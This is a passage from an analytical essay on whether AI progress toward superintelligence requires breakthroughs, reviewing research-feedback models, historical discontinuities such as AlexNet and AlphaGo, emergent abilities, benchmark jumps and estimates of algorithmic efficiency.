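R can also rise because laboratories learn from one another. Suppose an extra unit of capability at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 further units there and 0.4 at the other. Each laboratory's own ratio is below 1, but their combined ratio is 1.1. In one of Burtsev's simulations, three research groups that share improvements freely go from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years, although each alone is below the threshold. Three groups that share less take 6.1 years, despite a higher baseline of research effort and a shorter delay. These numbers are also illustrative, but they show that a change in how ideas spread can raise the ratio above 1, which the second premise says only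 step insights can do.

### A large speed-up with a ratio below 1

Progress can also become much faster even if the ratio never reaches 1. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* estimates how much automating AI research would speed up software progress without a software intelligence explosion. It credits the underlying point to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The calculator assumes computing power keeps growing at a steady percentage rate after automation. One reason for the speed-up is that the research workforce grows faster once research is automated, because better software and additional chips both add to it.

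The growth model gives a sense of the size. When growth is steady, software efficiency doubles r times for each doubling of research labour. After automation, labour doubles once for every doubling of chips and once for every doubling of software efficiency. If c and s are the numbers of doublings per year for chips and software, then

s = r · (c + s), so s = r · c / (1 − r)

If r is 0.7 and AI does the research, software doubles 2.3 times each time the supply of chips doubles. With human researchers whose numbers grew as fast as the chips, it would double only 0.7 times. Automation therefore makes steady software progress about 3.3 times as fast, even though the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. The speed-up lasts only while the supply of chips keeps growing.

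The factor is much smaller if researchers depend heavily on experiments. It falls from 3.3 to about 1.3 if labour has a weight of one-third, computation has a weight of two-thirds, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1.

A second effect doesn't require more chips. When automation first adds a huge number of researchers, progress jumps, then slows as returns diminish. Suppose that software efficiency now triples every year, that full automation makes progress eight times as fast at first, and that r is 0.7 and λ is 0.6. On a fixed stock of chips, software becomes roughly 100 times as efficient in the first year, equal to a little over four years of software progress at the old pace. The second year brings slightly less than two years' worth. If better software has supplied about half of recent AI progress, the first year brings about two years of overall AI progress at the old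 pace.

The initial jump may be less than eightfold, because many of the easiest improvements will already have been found during partly automated research. If the jump is fourfold, the first year brings about 2.7 years of software progress.

The speed-up could also be much smaller if AI systems learn slowly. Language models reason far faster than people, but they may learn deep new skills only when developers train a new version. Some research requires mastering one unfamiliar idea before the next one makes sense, and fast reasoning would help little with that. AI systems could then do all of AI research without making it much faster, until someone found a way for them to learn quickly. In that case, a takeoff would depend on a breakthrough, though possibly only one. But systems able to do every task within the current approach would probably have some ability to find significant advances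 themselves.

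## Have AI capabilities advanced in jumps?

If a takeoff needs breakthroughs, past breakthroughs should have left some trace in the record of AI capabilities, most obviously a sudden rise in measured capability. To decide which rises are large enough to matter, researchers need a way to measure them and a comparison with other technologies.

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group AI Impacts kept extending until 2020, measures the size of a jump as the number of years of earlier progress that arrived at once. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the machine is a 95-year discontinuity. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity large if it exceeds 100 years and moderate if it is between 10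 and 100 years. A discontinuity is "robust" if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Ten events brought more than a century of progress at once on a clear trend, and 53 others caused jumps that were smaller or less robust. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in 1858, brought roughly 2,000 years of progress in the speed of sending a short message across it. The first nuclear weapons brought roughly 7,000 years of progress in the energy released by a given weight of explosive. Particle accelerator performance never jumped by as much as ten years on any of the three measures AI Impacts checked.

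### What the base rate can support

These trends are far from a random sample. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected about ninety suggestions from readers, friends and online forums, and searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. They then pursued cases for which they could find data. Because they were looking for jumps, the share of their trends that contain a large, robust jump, 32%, is a loose upper limit for technology in general. Averaged across the trends, such jumps occurred about once every thousand years and accounted for 14% of all progress.

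Anyone who predicts that a given measure of AI will jump a century ahead of its trend next year therefore needs specific evidence. But the base rate is much less useful for smaller jumps in a fast-moving field, because the size of a jump in years depends on how fast the field was already moving. On a trend that grows by 1% a year, an improvement of about 10% is a ten-year discontinuity. On a trend that triples every year, as the efficiency of AI training may do, a ten-year discontinuity would require a 59,000-fold improvement. A single idea that made training five times as efficient would be worth only about a year and a half of progress. Machine learning could have had several such ideas without a discontinuity of the size AI Impacts was looking for.

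The answer also depends on which curve the researcher extends. The *Great Eastern*, a gigantic steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they had followed a steeper curve, which fits the data for British warships better.

Steady progress can also produce a jump when it crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further throughout the 1900s and 1910s, but their speed didn't count towards the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. The first to do so, in 1919, raised the speed record for carrying a military load across the ocean by the equivalent of 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

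Some breakthroughs change the pace of progress more than the level. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43. A ceramic discovered in 1987 raised the record temperature for superconductivity by 140 years' worth of progress, and the trend in the record then went from 0.41 degrees a year to 5.7. A lasting change of pace is closer to what the second premise attributes to step insights, and a search for jumps alone can miss it.

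Only two of the 38 trends concern AI. One is the rating of the best chess program on a long-running Swedish list, which never jumped by ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. Its largest jump, in 2007, was worth a little over five years. AI Impacts says in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that it has seen no argument that gives good reason to expect an unusually large jump on the way to human-level AI, but it considers the question open.

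### AlexNet

The other AI trend is image recognition. From 2010, research teams competed each year to write the program that best labelled photographs from a collection called ImageNet. The best entry mislabelled 28.2% of them in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%, while every other team got more than a quarter wrong. Within a few years nearly all serious entries were networks of the same kind, and people often date the rise of deep learning from AlexNet's result.

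Yet AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet was only three to six years ahead of the trend. The best error rate had fallen by 2.4 percentage points in the year before AlexNet, which then cut it by another 9.4. At the previous year's rate, that cut would have taken nearly four years instead of one, so AlexNet was about three years ahead. The plain error rate is a poor scale, however, because going from 50% to 49% is much easier than going from 2% to 1%. The lead is four years on a logarithmic scale and six using the reciprocal of the error rate.

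All three figures depend on a single earlier interval. If the 2011 winner had mislabelled 27% of the images, only slightly more than it did, AlexNet would be more than ten years ahead of the trend on the logarithmic scale and would count as a moderate discontinuity. Two years of data can't establish whether AlexNet was an ordinary advance.

AlexNet is also an imperfect example of a step insight, because it was a convolutional network, a type that dates from the 1980s. Its developers added some refinements, but much of the gain came from having enough data and computing power to train a large network, using graphics chips and more than a million labelled images.

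### AlphaGo

Go programs provide better evidence of a jump. In October 2015, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to nil. Five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Some experts, including the designer of a leading rival program, had thought such a win was about a decade away.

AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and both guided a search through possible continuations. Just before the match with Lee, Brundage warned in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* against crediting this method with the whole improvement. AlphaGo's largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, far more than any earlier Go program. The smallest version DeepMind tested, with 48 processors and one graphics chip, was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs, and additional hardware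 alone raised AlphaGo from the level of a good amateur to that of a professional.

AlphaGo also had an unusually large team. Between 15 and 20 people worked on it, compared with one or two on Facebook's program, and they trained it on a large collection of human games. Neural networks were already improving the other programs, and Facebook's had climbed two or three amateur ranks within months. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in computer Go to forecast superhuman play in four years, and he was off by only about a year. Brundage thought AlphaGo might be a few years ahead of the trend, but he wasn't sure it was ahead at all after allowing for the extra hardware, data and staff. The method clearly contributed something, since AlphaGo's networks beat every earlier program even without the search.

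Brundage also said that the method would deserve more credit if it could learn without human games. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which had a single network, learned only by playing against itself, and reached a superhuman level in three days. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson, who had expected accumulated knowledge and specialised components to matter more than a program's basic design. AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. A single laboratory had also pulled far ahead of everyone else. In about two years Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than all of them, without any program needing to improve itself.

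Training AlphaGo Zero took much more hardware than the four specialised Google chips Yudkowsky mentions, which are what it used to play. DeepMind reported 4.9 million practice games in those three days, at about 0.4 seconds a move. At 200 moves a game, that means about 1,500 games were running at once. The simpler method that replaced human knowledge still needed a great deal of hardware.

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool. Computer science already had many, such as methods for sorting lists and fitting lines to data, which outperform people at particular tasks. In his view, a system as broadly capable as a person would need a complicated combination of such tools, so finding another one is little evidence that a single project could outgrow the world economy. In *How Different AGI Software*, he accepts that a small, secretive team can sometimes greatly improve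 one product with one innovation, but he regards this as the exception.

Yudkowsky had anticipated the objection that Go is a closed world in which a program can generate its own experience. He answered that people also know the rules and can play as many games as they like, yet they took centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in days. This is a good argument that machines can learn fast where practice is quick. It applies less to research in which each attempt means training a new model, because AlphaGo Zero could not have played millions of games if each had taken a month.

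Christiano, who expects AI progress to be continuous, guessed in 2021 that AlphaGo Zero was about ten years ahead of the trend in playing strength. That would put it at AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity, but AI Impacts has not investigated the case. Christiano thinks such a jump was possible because so few people had worked on Go before DeepMind. A company would find it harder to get ten years ahead in a field where its rivals were already spending billions.

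Even if AlphaGo's jump was real, it doesn't show that a jump requires a large insight. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Yudkowsky's observation that AlphaGo contained little innovation compared with earlier AI, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". He concludes that an older program with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas may have much less than 95% of the ability. By the same reasoning, the twentieth idea may be small.

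### Abilities that appear as models grow

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay, Bommasani et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) could hardly do three-digit addition or two-digit multiplication, but accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion. On a set of exam questions covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did much better. Nobody could have predicted these improvements by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

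Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) objected in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how the tests are scored. Suppose an answer has five digits and earns a point only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3%. At 70% per digit it scores 17%, and at 90% it scores 59%. The model's accuracy on each digit rises steadily, but its score rises slowly at first and then sharply.

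"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that most of the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic disappeared when answers were scored by how far they were from the correct one. Testing with many more questions also showed that the smaller models sometimes got whole answers right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the apparent cases of emergence involved one of two measures, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. A harsh enough score even made ordinary image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly.

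Wei and colleagues had already suspected that scoring explained part of the effect, and later work suggests that it doesn't explain everything. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng, Dong and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On several tests, including the 57-subject exam, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. This happened even when the scoring gave partial credit. The loss fell smoothly during training, so some abilities seem to appear only after a model's steadily improving predictions pass a certain point.

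Such thresholds may be partly predictable. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace, Klein and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a particular task, which made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. They could sometimes use this shift in the threshold to predict when an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation. That warning is useful, but the increase in computation between successive generations of models is often more than fourfold.

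A jump that comes from all-or-nothing scoring can still matter in practice, because many real tasks are all-or-nothing too. A job of 100 actions, for example, fails if any one of them goes wrong. But emergence is evidence that such jumps don't require a breakthrough, since the models that Wei and colleagues compared within each family differed mainly in size and training.

### The faster pace since 2024

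Scores on a single test can jump while general ability rises smoothly, so a broad index gives a better view of the whole field. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, combined results from 8,858 pairs of tasks and datasets into one index. It has grown roughly exponentially, doubling every two and a half to three years, and has grown faster recently. The index rises when researchers introduce new tests as well as when scores improve, so it partly measures how active the field is. An average over thousands of tests would also hide a large jump on a few of them.

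The Epoch Capabilities Index suits the question better because it estimates the general ability of individual models. Its clearest recent candidate for a jump is OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024. This was one of the first reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for successful attempts). o1-preview scored 135.9, while the previous best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024, had scored 130.0.

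GPT-4 had scored 125.8 in March 2023, so the best score had risen by 4.2 points in about 15 months, or 3.3 points a year. At that rate, o1-preview's further gain of 5.9 points would have taken 1.8 years. It arrived less than three months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 1.6 years ahead of the pace since GPT-4.

This figure depends on the starting point. GPT-4 was exceptional. No later model has stayed on top of the index for a third as long, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A trend that starts from such a high point looks slow. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* extends the index back to December 2021 and finds a pace of about 8 points a year before April 2024, though the earliest scores are very uncertain. Against that pace, o1-preview was only about half a year ahead.

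The scores are also imprecise. In a later edition of the index, Epoch AI gives o1-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day, a score of 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. If the true value lies in that interval, the lead over the pace since GPT-4 is between about eight months and a little over two years, which is well short of ten years.

The change in pace is more striking than the jump. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began growing about 90% faster in April 2024, at 15 points a year instead of roughly 8. Epoch AI also finds a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task that a system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

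Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capabilities and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the measures, including the Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, gave strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023. Reasoning models seem to account for it. Since September 2024, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, while the best score among non-reasoning models has risen by only 6 points a year.

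If reasoning was a step insight, its effect was more like the printing press's than the atomic bomb's, because a new way of training models brought a modest jump and then roughly two years of faster progress. This somewhat supports the second premise, since it suggests that a new idea can make later gains larger or quicker.

Other explanations remain possible. After 2024 the leading companies put much of their effort into reasoning models, so other models may have improved slowly partly because they got less attention. Spending on chips and staff was also growing. Moreover, Epoch AI dates the faster growth of the index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* similarly dates the faster trend in the time horizon to around February or March 2024, and finds several models without built-in reasoning already on it. However, Epoch AI's analysis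 of the same measure puts the change in October. The two estimates are about seven months apart, so the data are probably too sparse to show whether the change came before or after the first reasoning models.

The faster pace may also be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes it to companies rapidly increasing the computation they spend on reinforcement learning, which started as a small share of the total. Once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable fraction of their computation, companies can no longer increase it so much faster than the rest. The essay therefore predicts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027. That would fit the first premise, that the gains from each new approach eventually diminish.

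The index shows no such slowdown so far. Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Progress may even be accelerating inside the companies. METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed, according to Globaia, a science-communication organisation. METR cautioned that the public has to rely on METR's judgement for this estimate much more than would be ideal.

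Most of the rise since 2024 has come in small steps. The Decoder counts 17 changes of leader on the index since February 2024, with the typical leader staying on top for about seven weeks. At 14 points a year, the index rises less than 2 points in that time. Releases from several competing companies now overlap so much that even a fairly large advance by one would hardly change the trend.

### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

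Scores on individual tests can still rise sharply. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions, which allow models to be compared like for like.

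A score of this kind can't keep rising steadily, because it can't go below 0% or above 100%. If most of the games are about equally hard, a system whose ability is rising will fail nearly all of them for a long time, then start to solve some, and soon solve nearly all. Its score will stay near 0%, rise quickly, and then level off near 100%, even though its ability improved steadily.

One way to allow for this is to convert the score into odds, the share a system gets right divided by the share it gets wrong. This is only an approximation, because it treats the score as a simple success rate. Claude Opus 5, which held the best score in July, provides a point in between.

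| Date in 2026 | Best score | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| 24 July | 30.2% | 0.43 |
| 3 September | 62.7% | 1.68 |

The odds multiplied by about 86 in the first four months and by about 3.9 in the next six weeks, close to tripling every month in both periods. The best score rose much faster after July than before in percentage points, but in odds the pace was, if anything, slightly slower. By AI Impacts' method, GPT-6 Astra was only about three months ahead of the pace between March and July, even on the raw percentages.

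Three points can't prove that the underlying trend was smooth. They could reflect a steady rise in ability or two separate advances that happened to fall on the same curve. Even if the trend was smooth, a tripling of the odds every month is very fast. But GPT-6 Astra was close to the existing trend on the Capabilities Index, which suggests that its general ability did not jump as its score on this test did.

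The way researchers design benchmarks makes such rises more likely. A new benchmark is most useful if current systems fail it, so designers choose tasks just beyond their abilities. Scores therefore start near zero and, if AI keeps improving, soon enter the steep part of the curve. A list of famous benchmarks would contain many sudden rises even if ability had never jumped.

The tools around a model can change the score as much as the model does. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with software that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game. The model was the same, but the score differed by 37 percentage points, more than the best like-for-like score gained between July and September. A developer who improved only those tools could have appeared to outsiders to have made a breakthrough.

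## How smooth is the measured trend in algorithmic efficiency?

Test scores depend on computing power and tools as well as on methods, so they can't show whether the methods improve smoothly. Researchers try to isolate the methods by measuring how much computation it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. They usually report that this amount falls by a constant factor each year. Some of that smoothness comes from how they draw the curve, so the trend is weaker evidence against the need for breakthroughs than it seems.

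### Matching AlexNet with less computation

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained a series of later networks until each matched AlexNet's accuracy at labeling photographs, and counted the arithmetic operations this took. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown estimated that hardware improved only 11-fold over the whole period.

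That trend rests on the six networks that held the record for a time:

| Network | Year | Gain over AlexNet | Gain over the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1× | – |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11× | 2.6× |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 21× | 1.9× |
| ShuffleNet, version 2 | 2018 | 25× | 1.2× |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 44× | 1.8× |

A 44-fold gain is about 5.5 doublings, and GoogLeNet alone accounted for 2.1 of them. After GoogLeNet, no network that Hernandez and Brown tested set a new record until 2017. A straight line fits these points fairly well, but so does a series of steps, with one large jump, a long flat stretch and several smaller jumps.

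The sizes of the steps are uncertain too. Hernandez and Brown found that a small change to the training schedule often raised a network's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, as large as most of the steps in the table. If AlexNet's developers had stopped training after 62 passes through the images instead of 90, they would have lost almost no accuracy, and the total gain would have been 30× instead of 44×.

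The method also leaves out AlexNet's own contribution, because the comparison starts with AlexNet. Nobody knows how much computation the methods of 2011 would have needed to reach the same accuracy. Hernandez and Brown suspect that the gains made when a system first reaches a new level are larger than the later savings. They suggest that scaling up an older game-playing program to AlphaGo's level could easily have taken 1,000 times as much computation or more.

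### A formula with a constant rate

Most later work on language models starts from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They gathered more than 400 models that researchers had tested on three standard collections of text, of which about 231 had enough information to use. For each model they had the loss (how badly it predicts the text), publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text.

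They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's loss to its size and its training data. In simplified form, it is

L = A / (N · e^(at))^α + B / (D · e^(bt))^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training data and t the time in years. A, B, α and β are constants. The two factors containing t represent algorithmic progress, since they make each parameter and each word of data more effective over time. Training computation is roughly proportional to N times D, so better methods multiply the effectiveness of a given amount of computation by e^(a+b) each year.

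On the best fit, a + b is about 1, so the computation needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho and colleagues extrapolate to a total gain of about 22,000× between 2014 and 2023, although later work often gives the period as 2012 to 2023. They call this extrapolation naive, and no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000×. The total also depends heavily on the doubling time. Over nine years, the gain is about 190× if efficiency doubles every 14.3 months and about 17 million× if it doubles every 4.5 months.

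This method can't detect steps because a and b are constants, so it fits a smooth exponential to any history. Suppose that efficiency stays flat for five years, jumps 1,024-fold overnight and then stays flat for another five years. If a researcher fits a constant rate to measurements spread evenly over the ten years, the best line has a doubling time of exactly eight months and explains 75% of the variation. The fitted gain over the whole decade is about 33,000×, which is 32 times the real one.

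The example shows that a doubling time of about eight months is compatible with very different histories, though nobody thinks language models improved in a single jump. Ho and colleagues say that their formula is unsuited to finding short-term changes of pace, and that experiments are a better way to measure what a particular innovation contributed.

They tested for a single lasting change in the rate of progress by letting the rate differ before and after a cutoff year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. The estimated rate was higher after the cutoff in every case, but the difference was large only for 2017, the year of the Transformer. For the other years it was usually slight, so they don't consider the result strong evidence of a drastic speed-up. But their test could easily miss a smaller change, so the lack of a clear break is also only weak evidence that progress was smooth.

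Other formulas also fit the data almost as well. In some of the roughly 90 versions that Ho and colleagues tried, better methods changed the exponents α and β over time, so the benefit of a new method depended on the size of the model. These versions predicted the loss of models left out of the fit about as accurately as the main version.

### Old levels and new ones

Another difficulty, besides the constant rate, is that "algorithmic progress" can mean two things. One is catch-up, the fall in the computation needed to match an ability that an earlier system had. The other is progress at the frontier, the improvement that better methods bring to the best systems for a given amount of computation.

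Catch-up can be much faster, because once a strong model exists, developers can train a smaller one on its outputs, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of an earlier language model, BERT, and took only 3% of the computation to train. But distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, and a takeoff depends on progress at the frontier, where no stronger model exists.

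Progress at the frontier is harder to measure, because measuring it directly would mean training a huge model with old methods, which hardly anyone has a reason to do. Researchers therefore train smaller models with those methods and extrapolate.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 essay by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measures the first kind for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several scores on a combined index of ten tests, the researcher drew a line through the models that had reached that score with less training computation than any earlier model had. On the median line, the computation needed falls 16-fold a year. A weighted average of the lines gives a 57-fold fall, rounded up to 60 in the title.

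Each line is based on only a few models, and the rates differ greatly. At one score, six record-holders in seven months give a rate of 30,000× a year, while at the next score up, two models released five weeks apart give 2.1× a year. These are too few points to tell whether efficiency improved steadily or in jumps.

In the comments, one critic blamed the high figures on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of computation. The researcher removed both, and the average fell only to 44× while the median stayed at 16×, so the critic withdrew that objection. The two remaining objections are that developers may tune newer models to do well on popular tests, and that reasoning models move some of the computation from training to use, where this method doesn't count it. The researcher forecast 20× for the following year,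 with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×, and the critic predicted a fall of about 13× for one score.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, come closer to measuring the frontier. They combined 1,324 results from 38 tests into a single ability score for each of 179 models, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. To isolate the effect of computation, they compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since models of the same generation share their methods and differ mainly in size. On average, ten times the computation added about 0.39 points. The best models gained about 0.30 points a year more than their computation could explain. Older methods would have needed about six times as much computation to produce that extra gain, so the researchers estimate progress at the frontier at about 6× a year.

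This approach allows models from the same year to differ in how good their methods are, so it could in principle show a sudden improvement. But the result depends heavily on which Llama generation is used for comparison. Llama 2 gives 4× a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and it isn't clear why. If one instead follows the models with the most efficient methods at each date, whether or not they are the most capable, the central estimate is 9×.

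| Estimate | What it measures | Central rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | cost of AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× | – |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | cost of predicting text | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | models with the most efficient methods | 9× | 3–40× |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | cost of matching earlier models | 16× or 57× | 2–200× (forecast) |

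The rates rise down the table, but this isn't good evidence of acceleration. The estimates cover different abilities as well as different years, and the later ones include more of the gains developers make after the main training run. Anson Ho, who worked on both studies listed under his name, gives an overall guess of 10× a year in Epoch AI's newsletter, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

Some estimates do agree closely. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, lists three that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. But they could agree by coincidence, since the first concerns text prediction, the second is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third comes from the falling price of open models.

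Changes of pace are also hard to detect with confidence. Ho and Denain's group tested a method for finding accelerations on artificial data in which ability rose at a constant rate. On average, it falsely reported an acceleration in 38% of cases. In the real data, the pace rose in April 2024 to 1.95 times its earlier level, just short of the group's twofold threshold.

### Why companies' choices distort the estimates

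A different problem affects nearly every estimate that relies on existing models instead of experiments. Companies may choose how much computation and data to use after seeing how good their methods are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this can bias the estimates in either direction.

If the companies with the best methods also have the most data, the fitted formula attributes improvements from better methods to the data, and it understates algorithmic progress. But a company with excellent methods might be able to release the leading model with only a modest amount of data, while a rival with worse methods needs far more. Data then appears less useful than it is, and the formula overstates algorithmic progress.

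Whitfill suspects that the 2024 formula from Ho and Besiroglu's group overstates the rate of progress. The group estimated the exponent for data, β, at about 0.04, but it is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the methods fixed. In the formula, the yearly fall in the data term depends on β multiplied by b, the rate of progress, so if β is nine times too small, b has to be about nine times too large to produce the same fall.

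If a ninefold error in the growth rate applied to the whole estimate, the doubling time would be more than six years instead of 8.4 months, and nine years of progress would have brought less than a threefold gain. Epoch AI's newsletter, in which Ho responds, calls the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

But the full correction is probably too large. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues measured directly how much less computation later models needed to match three older ones. The requirement halved every 5.9, 6.9 or 14.9 months, depending on the older model. This comparison doesn't use β, and although it has its own selection problems and measures catch-up to older models, it is hard to reconcile with a doubling time of six years. The 2025 study also avoids part of the bias, because it estimates the effect of computation among models built with the same methods, and it still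 finds rapid progress.

Whitfill describes the factor of nine as a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and Besiroglu's group suggest that one reason may be that many of their models fall in a range of training computation where high and low exponents give nearly the same result in their formula. To show how much the bias could matter, Whitfill simulated a field with a true rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when models with better methods also had more data, and 93% when they had less. He warns against taking the exact figures seriously, and recommends experiments in which researchers themselves assign the computation or the methods.

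### Progress in other algorithms

Computer science has a much longer record of improvements outside machine learning, and the steps in that record are often easy to see. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) traced the history of algorithm families, which are groups of methods for solving the same problem. An earlier version of the study, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, counts 25 algorithms for sorting a list.

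The study covered 113 families of algorithms with an average of eight algorithms each, only a few of which raised efficiency, according to *How Fast do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), a short summary of the study. A typical family therefore has a few distinct improvements and long periods without any. About half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved so much that people could use the algorithms in entirely new ways. For problems of moderate size, between 30% and 43% of the families improved at least as much as hardware did.

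Some of those improvements are huge. The maximum subarray problem asks which run of consecutive numbers in a list has the largest sum. An early method took about n³ steps for a list of n numbers, while the best one takes about n. Thompson's colleague Jayson Lynch told the Computing Community Consortium (2024) that this is a trillion-fold improvement for a list of a million numbers, compared with a 30,000-fold improvement in hardware over 30 years. But for a list of 100 numbers, the same change in algorithm gives only a 10,000-fold improvement, so even the size of a single advance depends on the size of the problem used to measure it.

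These are exact algorithms, which guarantee a correct answer, and their record may not carry over to machine learning. An exact algorithm that processes n numbers in n steps leaves little to improve, since it has to read all n numbers, whereas training a neural network has no such obvious limit.

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) shows a smoother trend in domains including chess, Go, physics simulations and solvers for logic problems. In many of them, better algorithms contributed 50–100% as much as better hardware, and progress was mostly incremental and fairly smooth on a scale of years. Hernandez and Brown report that Grace considered her figures optimistic, because people notice and measure fast-moving problems more than stagnant ones. For chess and Go, Grace attributed to software all the improvement that hardware doesn't explain, which makes it difficult to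 see the effects of individual ideas.

### How steps add up to a smooth curve

The jumps that Sherry and Thompson found are compatible with Grace's smooth curves. Most of Grace's domains combine many lines of work, and enough separate steps add up to a smooth total.

In a hypothetical field with 60 tasks, the best method for each task becomes 32 times as efficient once every five years and doesn't improve in between. The jumps are evenly staggered, so one happens each month. A 32-fold jump is five doublings, so each jump raises the average across the field by 5/60 of a doubling, or about 6%. The average therefore doubles every year, and a chart of it shows steady growth.

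The curve stays fairly regular even if the jumps come at random. If there are twelve jumps a year on average, about two years in three will have between 9 and 15, and the field will improve by between 1.7× and 2.4× in those years. An idea has to help many tasks at once to make a visible jump in the curve. If one idea brought a 32-fold gain to half the tasks in the same month, the average would rise 5.7-fold.

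So a smooth total is evidence against frequent large ideas that help a whole field, but not against large steps within each line of work. In the imaginary field, all progress comes from 32-fold jumps. If the research were left to AI systems that could make only small improvements, progress would stop, even though the field's chart would give no sign that it depended on large jumps.

Real measures combine lines of work in the same way. Hernandez and Brown describe a benchmark of 1,892 mixed-integer programming problems, a kind of optimisation problem common in business. Commercial software doubled in speed on this benchmark about every 13 months for 21 years. They attribute the smoothness of this trend partly to the number and variety of the problems. Douglas and Verstyuk mark ten individual increases on the curve of their index of AI progress, and the broadest involved 43 of the index's 8,858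 task-dataset pairs.

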